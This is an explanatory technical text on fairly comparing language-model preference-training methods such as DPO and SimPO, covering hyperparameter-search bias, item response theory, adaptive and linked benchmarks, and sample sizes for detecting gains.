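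One setting can matter more than the choice of method. ASFT, another one-stage method, originally had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on a summarization task rose by 43 points. A paper that used the original ASFT as its baseline could have reported a large gain for almost any other method.

### The best of ten equal runs

Trying more settings raises the best score even if every setting is equally good. Suppose a team trains ten models that all have a true win rate of 30% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With 805 prompts, each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 32.5% on average, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

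If the team compares this best run with a single run of an equally good DPO model, it will report a false gain of 2.5 points on average. Xu and colleagues took 2 points as the typical gain in recent papers.

The effect grows slowly with the number of settings:

| Settings tried | Best score minus true score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 3.1 |
| 45 | 3.5 |

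With independent noise of this size, luck alone would give a method with 45 settings a lead of about 1.2 points over one with nine, and a method with 24 settings a lead of about 1.8 points over one with three. Some settings really are better than others, so a longer search also finds real improvements. Those make the new model better, but they are weak evidence for the new method if DPO never got the same search.

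These figures are too high for most benchmarks, because all the runs answer the same prompts. If many of the prompts happen to suit the starting model, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't widen the best run's lead. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, the noise that differs between runs is 1.6 × √(1 − 0.5), or 1.1 points, and the best run leads the average by 1.7 points instead of 2.5. With a correlation of 0.75, it leads by 1.2 points.

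Even when methods are tested on the same prompts, scores still vary because of randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. A team can avoid bias from selecting its settings by choosing them on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

### Eight methods under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove these inequalities in a study first posted in 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026. Every method started from the same SFT model, which had been trained on about 208,000 conversations, and used the same 61,000 preference pairs. Every method also had a β, and for most methods the team tried at least six values of it with three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

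The team also trained a smaller model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. The table shows each method's best result. The AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are length-controlled, and the last column is calculated from the published search lists:

| Method | Type of loss | Summaries, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2.0, 3B model | AlpacaEval 2.0, 8B model | Settings tried on 8B |
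|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 18 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 18 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 7 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 24 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 28 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 36 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 24 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 24 |

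A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss separately raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score.

On the 8B model, the four pairwise methods scored within 1.5 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points, although Meng and colleagues had reported leads of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with other models. The four losses seem to perform similarly once each has suitable settings.

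The pairwise methods did clearly better than the pointwise ones. On Arena-Hard, the 8B models trained with pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and those trained with pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings on the same benchmarks they report, so all the scores are probably a little too high. But they tried at least as many settings for the pointwise methods as for any pairwise one, so luck in the search should have favored the pointwise methods.

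The team also checked how often chance would produce such a clean split. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and the actual grouping gave the largest difference of the 70 on every chat benchmark at 8B (p = 1/70, or 0.014). This p-value would overstate the evidence if the team noticed the grouping only after seeing the scores. However, the same split appeared with Mistral 7B, and with Qwen2.5 14B on mathematics problems, which are graded with an answer key instead of an AI judge.

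### Differences at intermediate difficulty

The choice of loss mattered much less for the 3B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the methods differ mainly on tasks that are neither very easy nor very hard for the model. Summarization was easy, and general chat was hard for a model of this size.

Ceilings and floors could produce the same pattern, since equal differences in log-odds look smaller near 0% and 100%. The group averages, converted to log-odds here, help to separate the two explanations:

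| | Pairwise average | Pointwise average | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 3B | 91.1% | 90.8% | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 3B | 11.0% | 10.5% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 8B | 27.7% | 22.6% | 5.13 | 0.27 |
| Arena-Hard, 8B | 20.1% | 15.3% | 4.85 | 0.33 |

If the 8B model's gap of 0.27 had held for the 3B model, pairwise methods would have led by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. They led by half a point, so the floor explains only part of the shrinkage. On the summaries, the same gap would have meant a lead of about 2 points. Each of those win rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so noise could have hidden much of that lead.

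On Arena-Hard, the pairwise methods led by 1.4 points on the 3B model, where no method scored above 6.8%. At such low scores, 1.4 points is at least 0.25 in log-odds, not far below the 0.33 for the 8B model. A floor effect can therefore explain most of the change between the two models on Arena-Hard, and the evidence that intermediate difficulty has a real effect comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2.0.

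Gorbatovski and colleagues propose a mechanism for such an effect. A pointwise loss also pushes the model to change its average score for each prompt, which doesn't help it rank the answers. A large model on an easy task has enough capacity to do both. On a very hard task, neither type of loss helps much. Between these extremes, using capacity to change the average score makes the pointwise methods less accurate.

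They tested the idea on tiny neural networks with artificial data in which some prompts had higher average scores than others. The two types of loss gave similar accuracy with one hidden unit, different accuracy with three, and equal accuracy with more than four. When all prompts had the same average score, the losses performed equally well at every size. This supports the mechanism, but the task was trivial for the largest networks, so a ceiling effect could have hidden any difference between the losses at that size.

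### Twenty variants of DPO with five seeds each

To compare methods fairly, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, changed the loss and kept the data, optimizer and learning rate the same, rather than tuning each method. The study has about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li trained the models on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested them mainly on 1,319 other problems from the same set. Without a hyperparameter search for each method, the whole study took only about 235 GPU-hours.

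Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other methods, which the study counts as 20 DPO variants. Each had five runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse:

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
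| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | under 0.0001 |

Even ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did not count as significant. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, the p-value had to be below 0.0026. Given the variation between seeds, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass.

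The correction is a reasonable guard against false positives, but with five seeds it makes real gains very hard to detect. Li writes that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain. The standard deviations in the results are too large for that, and the test would usually miss even a 4-point gain. The study shows that no variant beat DPO by a very large margin under these settings, but not that all the losses work equally well.

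Li found that the software had kept the training examples in the same order whatever the random seed, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses in all five runs. The five runs of those methods may therefore understate how much training varies. After fixing the fault, Li retrained SFT and four preference methods three times each on the 1.5B model, and the ranking of the five stayed the same.

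### Rankings that change with model size and with the test

Li's most striking result is that SimPO was the worst of these five methods on the 1.5B model and the best on the 7B model. The usual scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format. Li also scored the 7B models with a more lenient rule for finding the answer:

| Method | 1.5B, strict format | 7B, strict format | 7B, lenient scoring |
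|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under lenient scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth on the 7B model and DPO ranks first. SFT still falls from first on the small model to last on the large one, so model size seems to affect the ranking. But SimPO's rise to first place depends on how the test treats formatting.

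On the 1.5B model, the scores of five methods, including one that uses reinforcement learning, spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems. All five scored about 27% on MATH, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the small spread. The spread also falls in log-odds, from 0.78 to 0.03, so the choice of scale hardly matters.

A better explanation is that the models had trained only on GSM8K problems. Across three general reasoning tests, every 1.5B model's average stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. If training barely changes a model's ability on a test, the choice of training method cannot make much difference there. The MATH result is good evidence that the gains did not transfer, but it gives little indication of which method would work best for training on harder problems.

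### Why identical settings can be unfair

SimPO accounts for more than half of the 19.3-point spread on GSM8K, since the other four methods are within 8.9 points of each other. Li writes that the variants used their published default settings, but the listed settings give SimPO a β of 0.1, the same as DPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5.

β has a different meaning in the two methods. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference model. For answers of 200 tokens, a β of 2 in SimPO gives each token the same weight as a β of 0.01 in DPO. SimPO also has a second setting, γ, which is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead:

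chance that the preferred answer wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(m − n) − γ)))

Here m and n are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the formula gives 50% only when m − n reaches 5, which means the preferred answer's tokens are, on average, about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. With β at 2 and γ at 1, they need to be only 1.6 times as likely. Under Li's settings hardly any pair could reach the target, so training would keep pushing almost equally hard on every pair, including those the model already ranked correctly.

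Other researchers have searched very different ranges for SimPO's β. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tries values from 0.3 to 3, and *Dr. SoW* (2024) tries values from 10 to 18. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best value was between 0.5 and 2 for chat and summaries but 20 for mathematics. One reason for the variation, according to *ξ-DPO* (2026), is that β also controls how strongly training ignores pairs that the model already separates well, so the best value depends on how far apart the answers in the data are.

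The mathematics experiments are the closest match to Li's because they also used Qwen2.5 models. On the 7B model, the best β was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. If the same values suit Li's data, Li's shared β of 0.1 was about right for DPO but 200 times too small for SimPO. This would help explain why SimPO did badly on Li's 1.5B model, but it cannot be the only reason, because the same settings gave SimPO the highest strict score on Li's 7B model.

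### When both methods get a serious search

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, searched both methods' settings before comparing them. They tried seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then tested four more learning rates on the two best settings for each. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
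| Llama 3.2 3B after the team's own SFT | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after the team's own SFT | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% |

SimPO beat DPO when training started from the team's own SFT models, but DPO was slightly ahead when it started from the finished Instruct models. The preference data also differed, because the Instruct models trained on pairs of their own answers. The two answers in each of those pairs were closer in length, and Pan and colleagues suggest that this left less for SimPO's averaging over tokens to correct.

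The first row conflicts with the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, who also trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraChat and UltraFeedback. They found DPO ahead of SimPO by 0.9 points, whereas Pan and colleagues found SimPO ahead by 2.6. The two teams used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data in the SFT stage, and noise probably contributed as well. When one carefully tuned method leads another by a small margin, the lead may not hold under another team's training setup.

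Training time also needs to be equal. Pan and colleagues propose Pre-DPO, which first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the original model and runs DPO with the trained model as the reference. This takes about twice as much training, so they also ran ordinary DPO for two passes through the data. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the longer DPO run scored 35.2% and Pre-DPO scored 39.3%. The extra training therefore does not seem to explain the gain, although the 4.1-point difference is less than two standard errors if the two scores are independent.

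Even when two methods are tuned equally, the result can depend on which settings are compared. Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium, with a reward model as judge. DPO won 47.5% of the time when each method used its best settings, but only 44.3% when each used the setting at the 75th percentile of its results. The two methods are close at their best, but SimPO's performance drops less when the settings are merely good. A researcher who wants to know which loss can achieve more should compare the best settings, while a developer who can do only a few runs has reason to prefer the method that is easier to tune.

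## Keeping test items informative as models improve

Researchers cannot tell two methods apart on a test that is easy for both models, however carefully they tune the methods. Benchmark developers usually respond with a harder version, but newer models soon do well on that too, and scores on the old and new versions are hard to compare. Educational testers faced these problems long ago, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their solutions.

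### Adaptive testing

In computerized adaptive testing, the next item depends on the test taker's answers so far. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the idea to language models and called it Fluid Benchmarking. It relies on each item's difficulty and discrimination, which they had estimated from the results of 102 earlier models. Testing a new model then takes four steps:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the assumed average.
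2. Give the model the item with the most information at its current estimate.
3. Re-estimate its ability from all its answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has answered a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2, and the testers assume in advance that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model gets it right, its estimated ability rises to 0.52, so the second item has a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to 0.16, so the third item is slightly easier. After two answers, the standard error has fallen from 1 to 0.59.

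In one experiment, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items for the earliest versions of a model in training and more than 80 midway through.

They tested the method on versions of six language models saved during pretraining, using six benchmarks. One comparison drew items at random and reported accuracy, and another drew items at random but estimated ability with IRT:

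| | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank, 50 items | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Error in predicted rank, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumps between saved versions, 50 items | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Jumps between saved versions, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The first two rows measure how well one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another that tests the same skill. Most of the improvement in these predictions came from IRT. The choice of items hardly mattered for them with 500 items, but it contributed most to smoothing the training curves. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag was nearly flat over the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability kept rising.

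Adaptive testing also picked fewer mislabeled items. A session of 100 random MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 when Fluid Benchmarking chose the items. Mislabeled items often distinguish poorly between strong and weak models, so the method rarely picks them.

The main weakness of Fluid Benchmarking is that it estimates item difficulty from the results of earlier models. It assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved, and a much stronger model would soon reach those items. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly refitting the item parameters with new models.

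### When random items work just as well

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks, holding ten models out of the calibration each time. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 ranked the held-out models much as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items.

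On HarmBench, however, random selection did just as well as adaptive testing, and on SafetyBench it did better. Random selection needed about 556 of SafetyBench's 11,435 items to reach 0.90, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000. One possible reason is that only 19 models remained to calibrate all those items. With so few models, some items appear highly discriminating by chance, and adaptive testing will pick many of them because it favors discriminating items. This can't be the whole explanation, because 19 models were enough to give adaptive testing a small advantage on WMDP, a test of biology knowledge with 1,273 items.

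Adaptive testing can also make comparisons of preference methods less precise, because it may give the two trained models different items rather than the same prompts. A fixed set of informative items avoids this. When Spagliardi and colleagues chose six AIR-Bench items once and used them for every model, the correlation was 0.88, only slightly below the adaptive result.

### Writing items for empty stretches of difficulty

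Adaptive testing can only choose from existing items. To fill coverage gaps, Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill, which uses a language model to rewrite those items to a chosen difficulty.

If a benchmark has no items between difficulties of 0.50 and 0.60, BenchFill tries to create one at 0.55. The rewriting model receives the items nearest that target, along with their difficulties, and writes four variants of each of four items. GPT-5.4 checks the variants' answers. BenchFill then estimates each valid variant's difficulty from how often models of known ability solve it. For example, if a model with an ability of 1.0 solves a variant 27% of the time, the Rasch model implies a difficulty of 2.0, before Sun and colleagues rescale difficulties to run from 0 to 1. The variants closest to the target become the starting points for the next round. After at most eight rounds, BenchFill proposes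 the closest variant for human experts to review.

Adding three BenchFill items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Placing three items exactly at the midpoints of the gaps would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. Sun and colleagues also used BenchFill to enlarge four mathematics contests, for example from 40 to 80 problems for AMC 2023.

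The selected items missed their target difficulties by only 0.005 on average, but this probably understates the true error. BenchFill picks the closest of up to 128 variants, which favors variants whose estimated difficulty is close to the target by luck. The results measure how well the items fill the gaps, but not whether the fuller benchmarks detect training gains that the originals missed.

BenchFill adds items between the easiest and the hardest existing ones, so it cannot help a benchmark whose hardest items have become easy. It would also be harder to use for preferences than for mathematics, because a rewritten mathematics problem has an answer to check, while someone still has to decide which of two rewritten responses, such as apologies to a sister, people would prefer.

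### Linking an old version to a new one

Researchers can't track progress from one version of a benchmark to the next unless something connects the two. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes, for example, that newer models generally scored higher on MMLU-Pro than older models had on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. The averages alone can't show how much of this difference comes from better models and how much from leaked test items.

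Testers can connect two versions by keeping some items in both. Suppose a benchmark's maintainers write a harder version but keep three old items, and fit the Rasch model to each version separately. Each scale has its own zero point, so the shared items get different difficulties:

| Shared item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
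| B | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The average difference is 1.4, so adding 1.4 converts a value from the new scale to the old one. If last year's best model had an ability of 1.2 on the old scale and this year's has 0.9 on the new one, this year's model is at 2.3 on the old scale, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds.

This year's model could look worse on raw scores even though it has improved. Last year's model would get 77% on old items with a difficulty of 0, while this year's would get only 57% on new items with a difficulty of 2.0 on the old scale.

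Linking works only if the shared items stay as hard as they were. Suppose item C leaked into the new models' training data, so that its difficulty on the new scale fell to −0.7. The average difference would rise to 1.73, and the gain would appear to be 1.43 instead of 1.1. With more shared items, one leaked item would distort the average less and be easier to spot.

Maintainers can link two versions of a benchmark through shared models instead of shared items. If a win-rate benchmark gets a new opponent, they can rerun several old candidates against it with the same prompts and judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every candidate's log-odds of winning should change by about the same amount, which gives the conversion between versions. Changing the opponent and the judge together, as AlpacaEval 2.0 did, makes the conversion much harder.

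### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, links dozens of benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The dataset had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, but enough models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks to connect them.

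The method applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It predicts a model's score from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

To fix the scale, Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale but very different slopes. The last two rows are calculated from the formula:

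| Model's index value | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty level much better than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Going from 166 to 174 raises a model's expected ARC-AGI score by only about one percentage point, but its WeirdML score by seven.

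Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's position, so Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. It also gives each model a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the model's index value with 90% probability under the statistical model. Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues warn that the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

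Epoch AI periodically updates the data behind the index, so values from different dates may not be directly comparable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while *The Epoch Brief* of October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts it at 166.

A single score can also hide differences between skills. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but scored lower in software engineering, 164 to 167.

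### Calibrating right answers and preferences together

The Epoch index links benchmark scores, but researchers who study preference methods also need to calibrate prompts that have no answer key. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted one set of model abilities to prompts with and without answer keys. They tested 18 models on coding, mathematics and other expert knowledge, plus a set of everyday requests that had only preference data.

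For right-or-wrong items, DualEval uses the two-parameter model. For open-ended prompts, it assumes that each model has some chance of handling the prompt well, given by the same formula, and that

chance that A's answer is preferred to B's = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(p − q)))

Here p and q are the two models' chances of success, and γ sets how strongly a difference in success affects the preference. With γ at its starting value of 4, if A has an 80% chance of success and the other model has 50%, A has a 77% chance of being preferred. If the chances are 99% and 98%, the preference is almost even. Assuming that similar success rates lead to a near-even preference is questionable for preference tests, because people can clearly prefer one of two good answers.

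The preferences came from Arena's own reward model, which agreed with people on 72–88% of pairs with a clear human winner. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a public reward model that agreed on 57–71%. This table shows how closely each ranking matched Arena's public rankings, which use human votes:

| Data used | Coding | Mathematics | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong items only | 0.763 | 0.682 | 0.701 |
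| Preferences only, Arena's reward model | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| Both, Arena's reward model | 0.845 | 0.703 | 0.833 |
| Preferences only, public reward model | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.247 |
| Both, public reward model | 0.789 | 0.692 | 0.657 |

With the better reward model, preferences alone matched human voters best in all three domains. With the weaker reward model, adding right-or-wrong items helped a great deal, but the result was about as good as using those items alone. Joint calibration therefore seems to help mainly when the reward model is weak. Arena's reward model has an advantage in this comparison if it was trained on the same kind of votes that produce the public rankings.

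The 10% of items that DualEval estimated to be most informative reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of at least 0.95 in all three domains. Li and colleagues chose and tested these items with the same 18 models, so the correlation would probably be lower for new models. They advise recalibrating as models change.

### High ability estimates that rest on a few items

Item response theory (IRT) can appear to restore the differences between models on a saturated test without any new items. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts that try to provoke harmful answers, 67 of the 77 models in Spagliardi and colleagues' study responded safely more than 95% of the time. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could be almost five units apart in estimated ability.

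These two scores do reflect a real difference, since 43 unsafe responses against one is far more than chance would produce. But the exact position of the safer model is very uncertain. Suppose all 1,000 items have a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 1:

| | 957 safe responses | 999 safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ability | 1.10 | 4.91 |
| Standard error | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Ability after one more unsafe response | 1.08 | 4.21 |
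| Ability if testers assume a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | 1.08 | 3.42 |

One more unsafe response barely changes the first model's estimate but lowers the second's by 0.7. On Anthropic Red Team, an AI judge decides which responses are safe, so one mistake by the judge could have the same effect. The assumption in the last row, which Spagliardi and colleagues also make, lowers the second estimate by 1.5 and hardly affects the first.

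An item gives little information about a model's ability when the model is almost certain to pass it. The 1,000 items give a total information of about 1 for the second model, compared with 41 for the first. An ability estimate of 6.06 therefore needs an error bar, and a ranking of models near the top can be mostly noise even when their estimated abilities are far apart.

The abilities also ranked models almost exactly as their safety scores did, with correlations of 0.97 to 1.00 across the six benchmarks. Most of the extra spread therefore comes from stretching the top of the scale, as log-odds do. This makes differences between models easier to see, but getting more evidence about those differences requires harder items.

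### What harder items cost

Hard items are more difficult to label because fewer people can check them. An AI-assisted audit of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, found that about 42% of them needed correction or removal (Tech Jacks Solutions, *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems*). Correcting them raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar (backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*).

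Selecting items that strong models fail also concentrates wrong labels. Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, 20 of them mislabeled. A strong model fails 5% of the correctly labeled items, or 49, and its answers differ from 18 of the 20 wrong labels. If the developers keep only the 67 items marked wrong, the share of mislabeled items rises from 2% to 27%. Selecting items by discrimination is safer, as long as the calibration included enough models.

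Filtering by failure is also biased against the model used as the filter. Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of solving every item in a pool, and the developers keep only the items A failed. A scores 0% if they reuse its old answers, while the equally good B scores about 50%. Rerunning A would fix this if its failures were due to chance, but if A has lasting weaknesses that B lacks, the benchmark will keep favoring B. A preference method applied to B could then look better than the same method applied to A, or to another model with A's weaknesses.

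Finally, harder tests can become less representative of what people ask. Difficult problems with checkable answers are easiest to find in mathematics and programming, and all 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0 come from these two subjects. A method that mainly improves apologies or travel advice may show little gain on those prompts, even if users would notice a large improvement. Matching the difficulty of real requests would not solve this on its own, because a hard integral and a letter to a grieving friend can be equally difficult for a model but test different skills.

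## Planning a comparison and checking a reported gain

Even with informative test items, researchers still have to decide what claim to test, which models to compare, and how many prompts and training runs to use. It is best to decide in that order, because each choice depends on the ones before it.

Suppose a team trains one model with DPO and another with a new preference method, then tests both against the same strong opponent on 805 prompts. An AI judge picks a winner on every prompt. The DPO model wins 30% of the time and the new model 34%, so the team claims a 4-point improvement over DPO.

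### What the claim is about

The claim could be about the two models or about the two methods. A company that has to release one of these models only needs to know which gives better answers, and one training run of each is enough for that. A researcher choosing a method wants to know whether the new one would usually produce a better model if someone trained again, which takes several training runs and equal tuning to establish. Extending the claim to other starting models or data takes experiments on those too.

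Before testing, the team should also decide the smallest gain that would matter and whether it wants to detect losses. A one-sided test needs fewer prompts than a two-sided one, but it can't show that the new method is worse.

### Which models to compare

The claim is about two models, but the test compares each of them with a third. The two win rates differ by 0.18 in log-odds, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the new model would win about 55% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. On 805 prompts, a direct win rate of 54.6% would be 2.6 standard errors above 50%. Comparing both models with a third takes twice as many judgments and gives a gap of about two standard errors, as calculated below. A direct comparison also needs no assumption about how wins against one model translate into wins against another.

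Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise researchers comparing a new training method with a similar existing one to use the newly trained model as the opponent. For up to three models, they recommend comparing every pair. With four or more, researchers may still not need a full ranking. Researchers who propose a new method, a cheaper version and an enhanced version, for example, can compare the new method with DPO, the enhanced version with the new method, and the cheaper version with both. They can then report those win rates without giving any model an overall score.

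A researcher who compares every pair can fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the results, which combines the direct and indirect evidence about each pair. The fit needs checking, because a single strength per model may not explain all the win rates. Suppose the new model beats the DPO model 55% of the time, and the DPO model beats a SimPO model 54% of the time. Adding the log-odds predicts that the new model will beat the SimPO model 59% of the time. If it wins only 52%, and each comparison uses 805 prompts, the results differ from the prediction by about 2.3 standard errors, and the separate win rates are more trustworthy than the fitted strengths.

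A public leaderboard needs a full ranking, and its entries arrive over months or years. Adding a 23rd model takes one judgment per prompt with a fixed opponent, but 22 in a full tournament. Leaderboards therefore need fixed opponents, preferably mid-ranked models. Using several opponents makes the ranking more stable, but the choice of the first one matters a lot. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, a single opponent chosen at random gave an average agreement of 0.92 with the full tournament, compared with 0.82 when the strongest model was the opponent.

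A leaderboard's error bars can't settle every comparison, because one error bar per model cannot be right for all pairs (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Two models trained from the same SFT model tend to win and lose on the same prompts, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than the difference between either model's score and an unrelated model's.

### How many prompts

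Both candidates in the invented claim answered the same prompts, and the analysis should make use of that. For each prompt, subtract the DPO model's result from the new model's. The difference is 1 if only the new model beat the opponent, −1 if only the DPO model did, and 0 if they got the same verdict. The average of these differences is the gain, and

standard error of the gain = √((d − g²) / n)

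where d is the share of prompts with different verdicts, g is the gain and n is the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired calculation like this whenever two models answer the same questions.

Suppose the verdicts differ on 30% of the prompts, with only the new model winning on 137 and only the DPO model winning on 105. The other 563 prompts give no evidence about which model is better.

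| Analysis | Standard error, in points | Gain in standard errors | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the scores as independent | 2.3 | 1.7 | −0.6 to 8.6 |
| Paired | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 to 7.8 |

The paired result passes the usual threshold of 1.96, but only just, and the true gain could be close to zero.

A reader who sees only the two win rates can't do the paired calculation. Miller suggests publishing the correlation between the two models' scores, which is 0.31 in this example and is enough to recover the paired standard error. Without it, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. This gives 1.7 points here, which is a little too low. Wang's evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold as well for judged preferences.

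The same formula helps with planning. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level,

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Reliably detecting a true gain of 4 points would take about 1,460 prompts, so with 805 the team had only about a 55% chance of detecting it. The gains detected in small tests are also exaggerated on average. If many teams ran this experiment and the true gain were 4 points, the teams with significant results would report an average gain of 5.4 points.

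For direct comparisons, the number needed depends on the win rate among decisive verdicts, meaning those that are not ties:

| Direct win rate | Decisive comparisons, one-sided test | Decisive comparisons, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| 53% | 1,700 | 2,200 |
| 54% | 960 | 1,200 |
| 55% | 620 | 780 |

A rise from 30% to 32% against an outside opponent corresponds to a direct win rate of about 52%. If the judge declares a tie on a fifth of the prompts, detecting this difference with a one-sided test requires about 4,800 prompts, six times as many as AlpacaEval has. A team that checks its results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one will get false alarms more than 5% of the time, unless it uses a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks, such as the one Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues propose.

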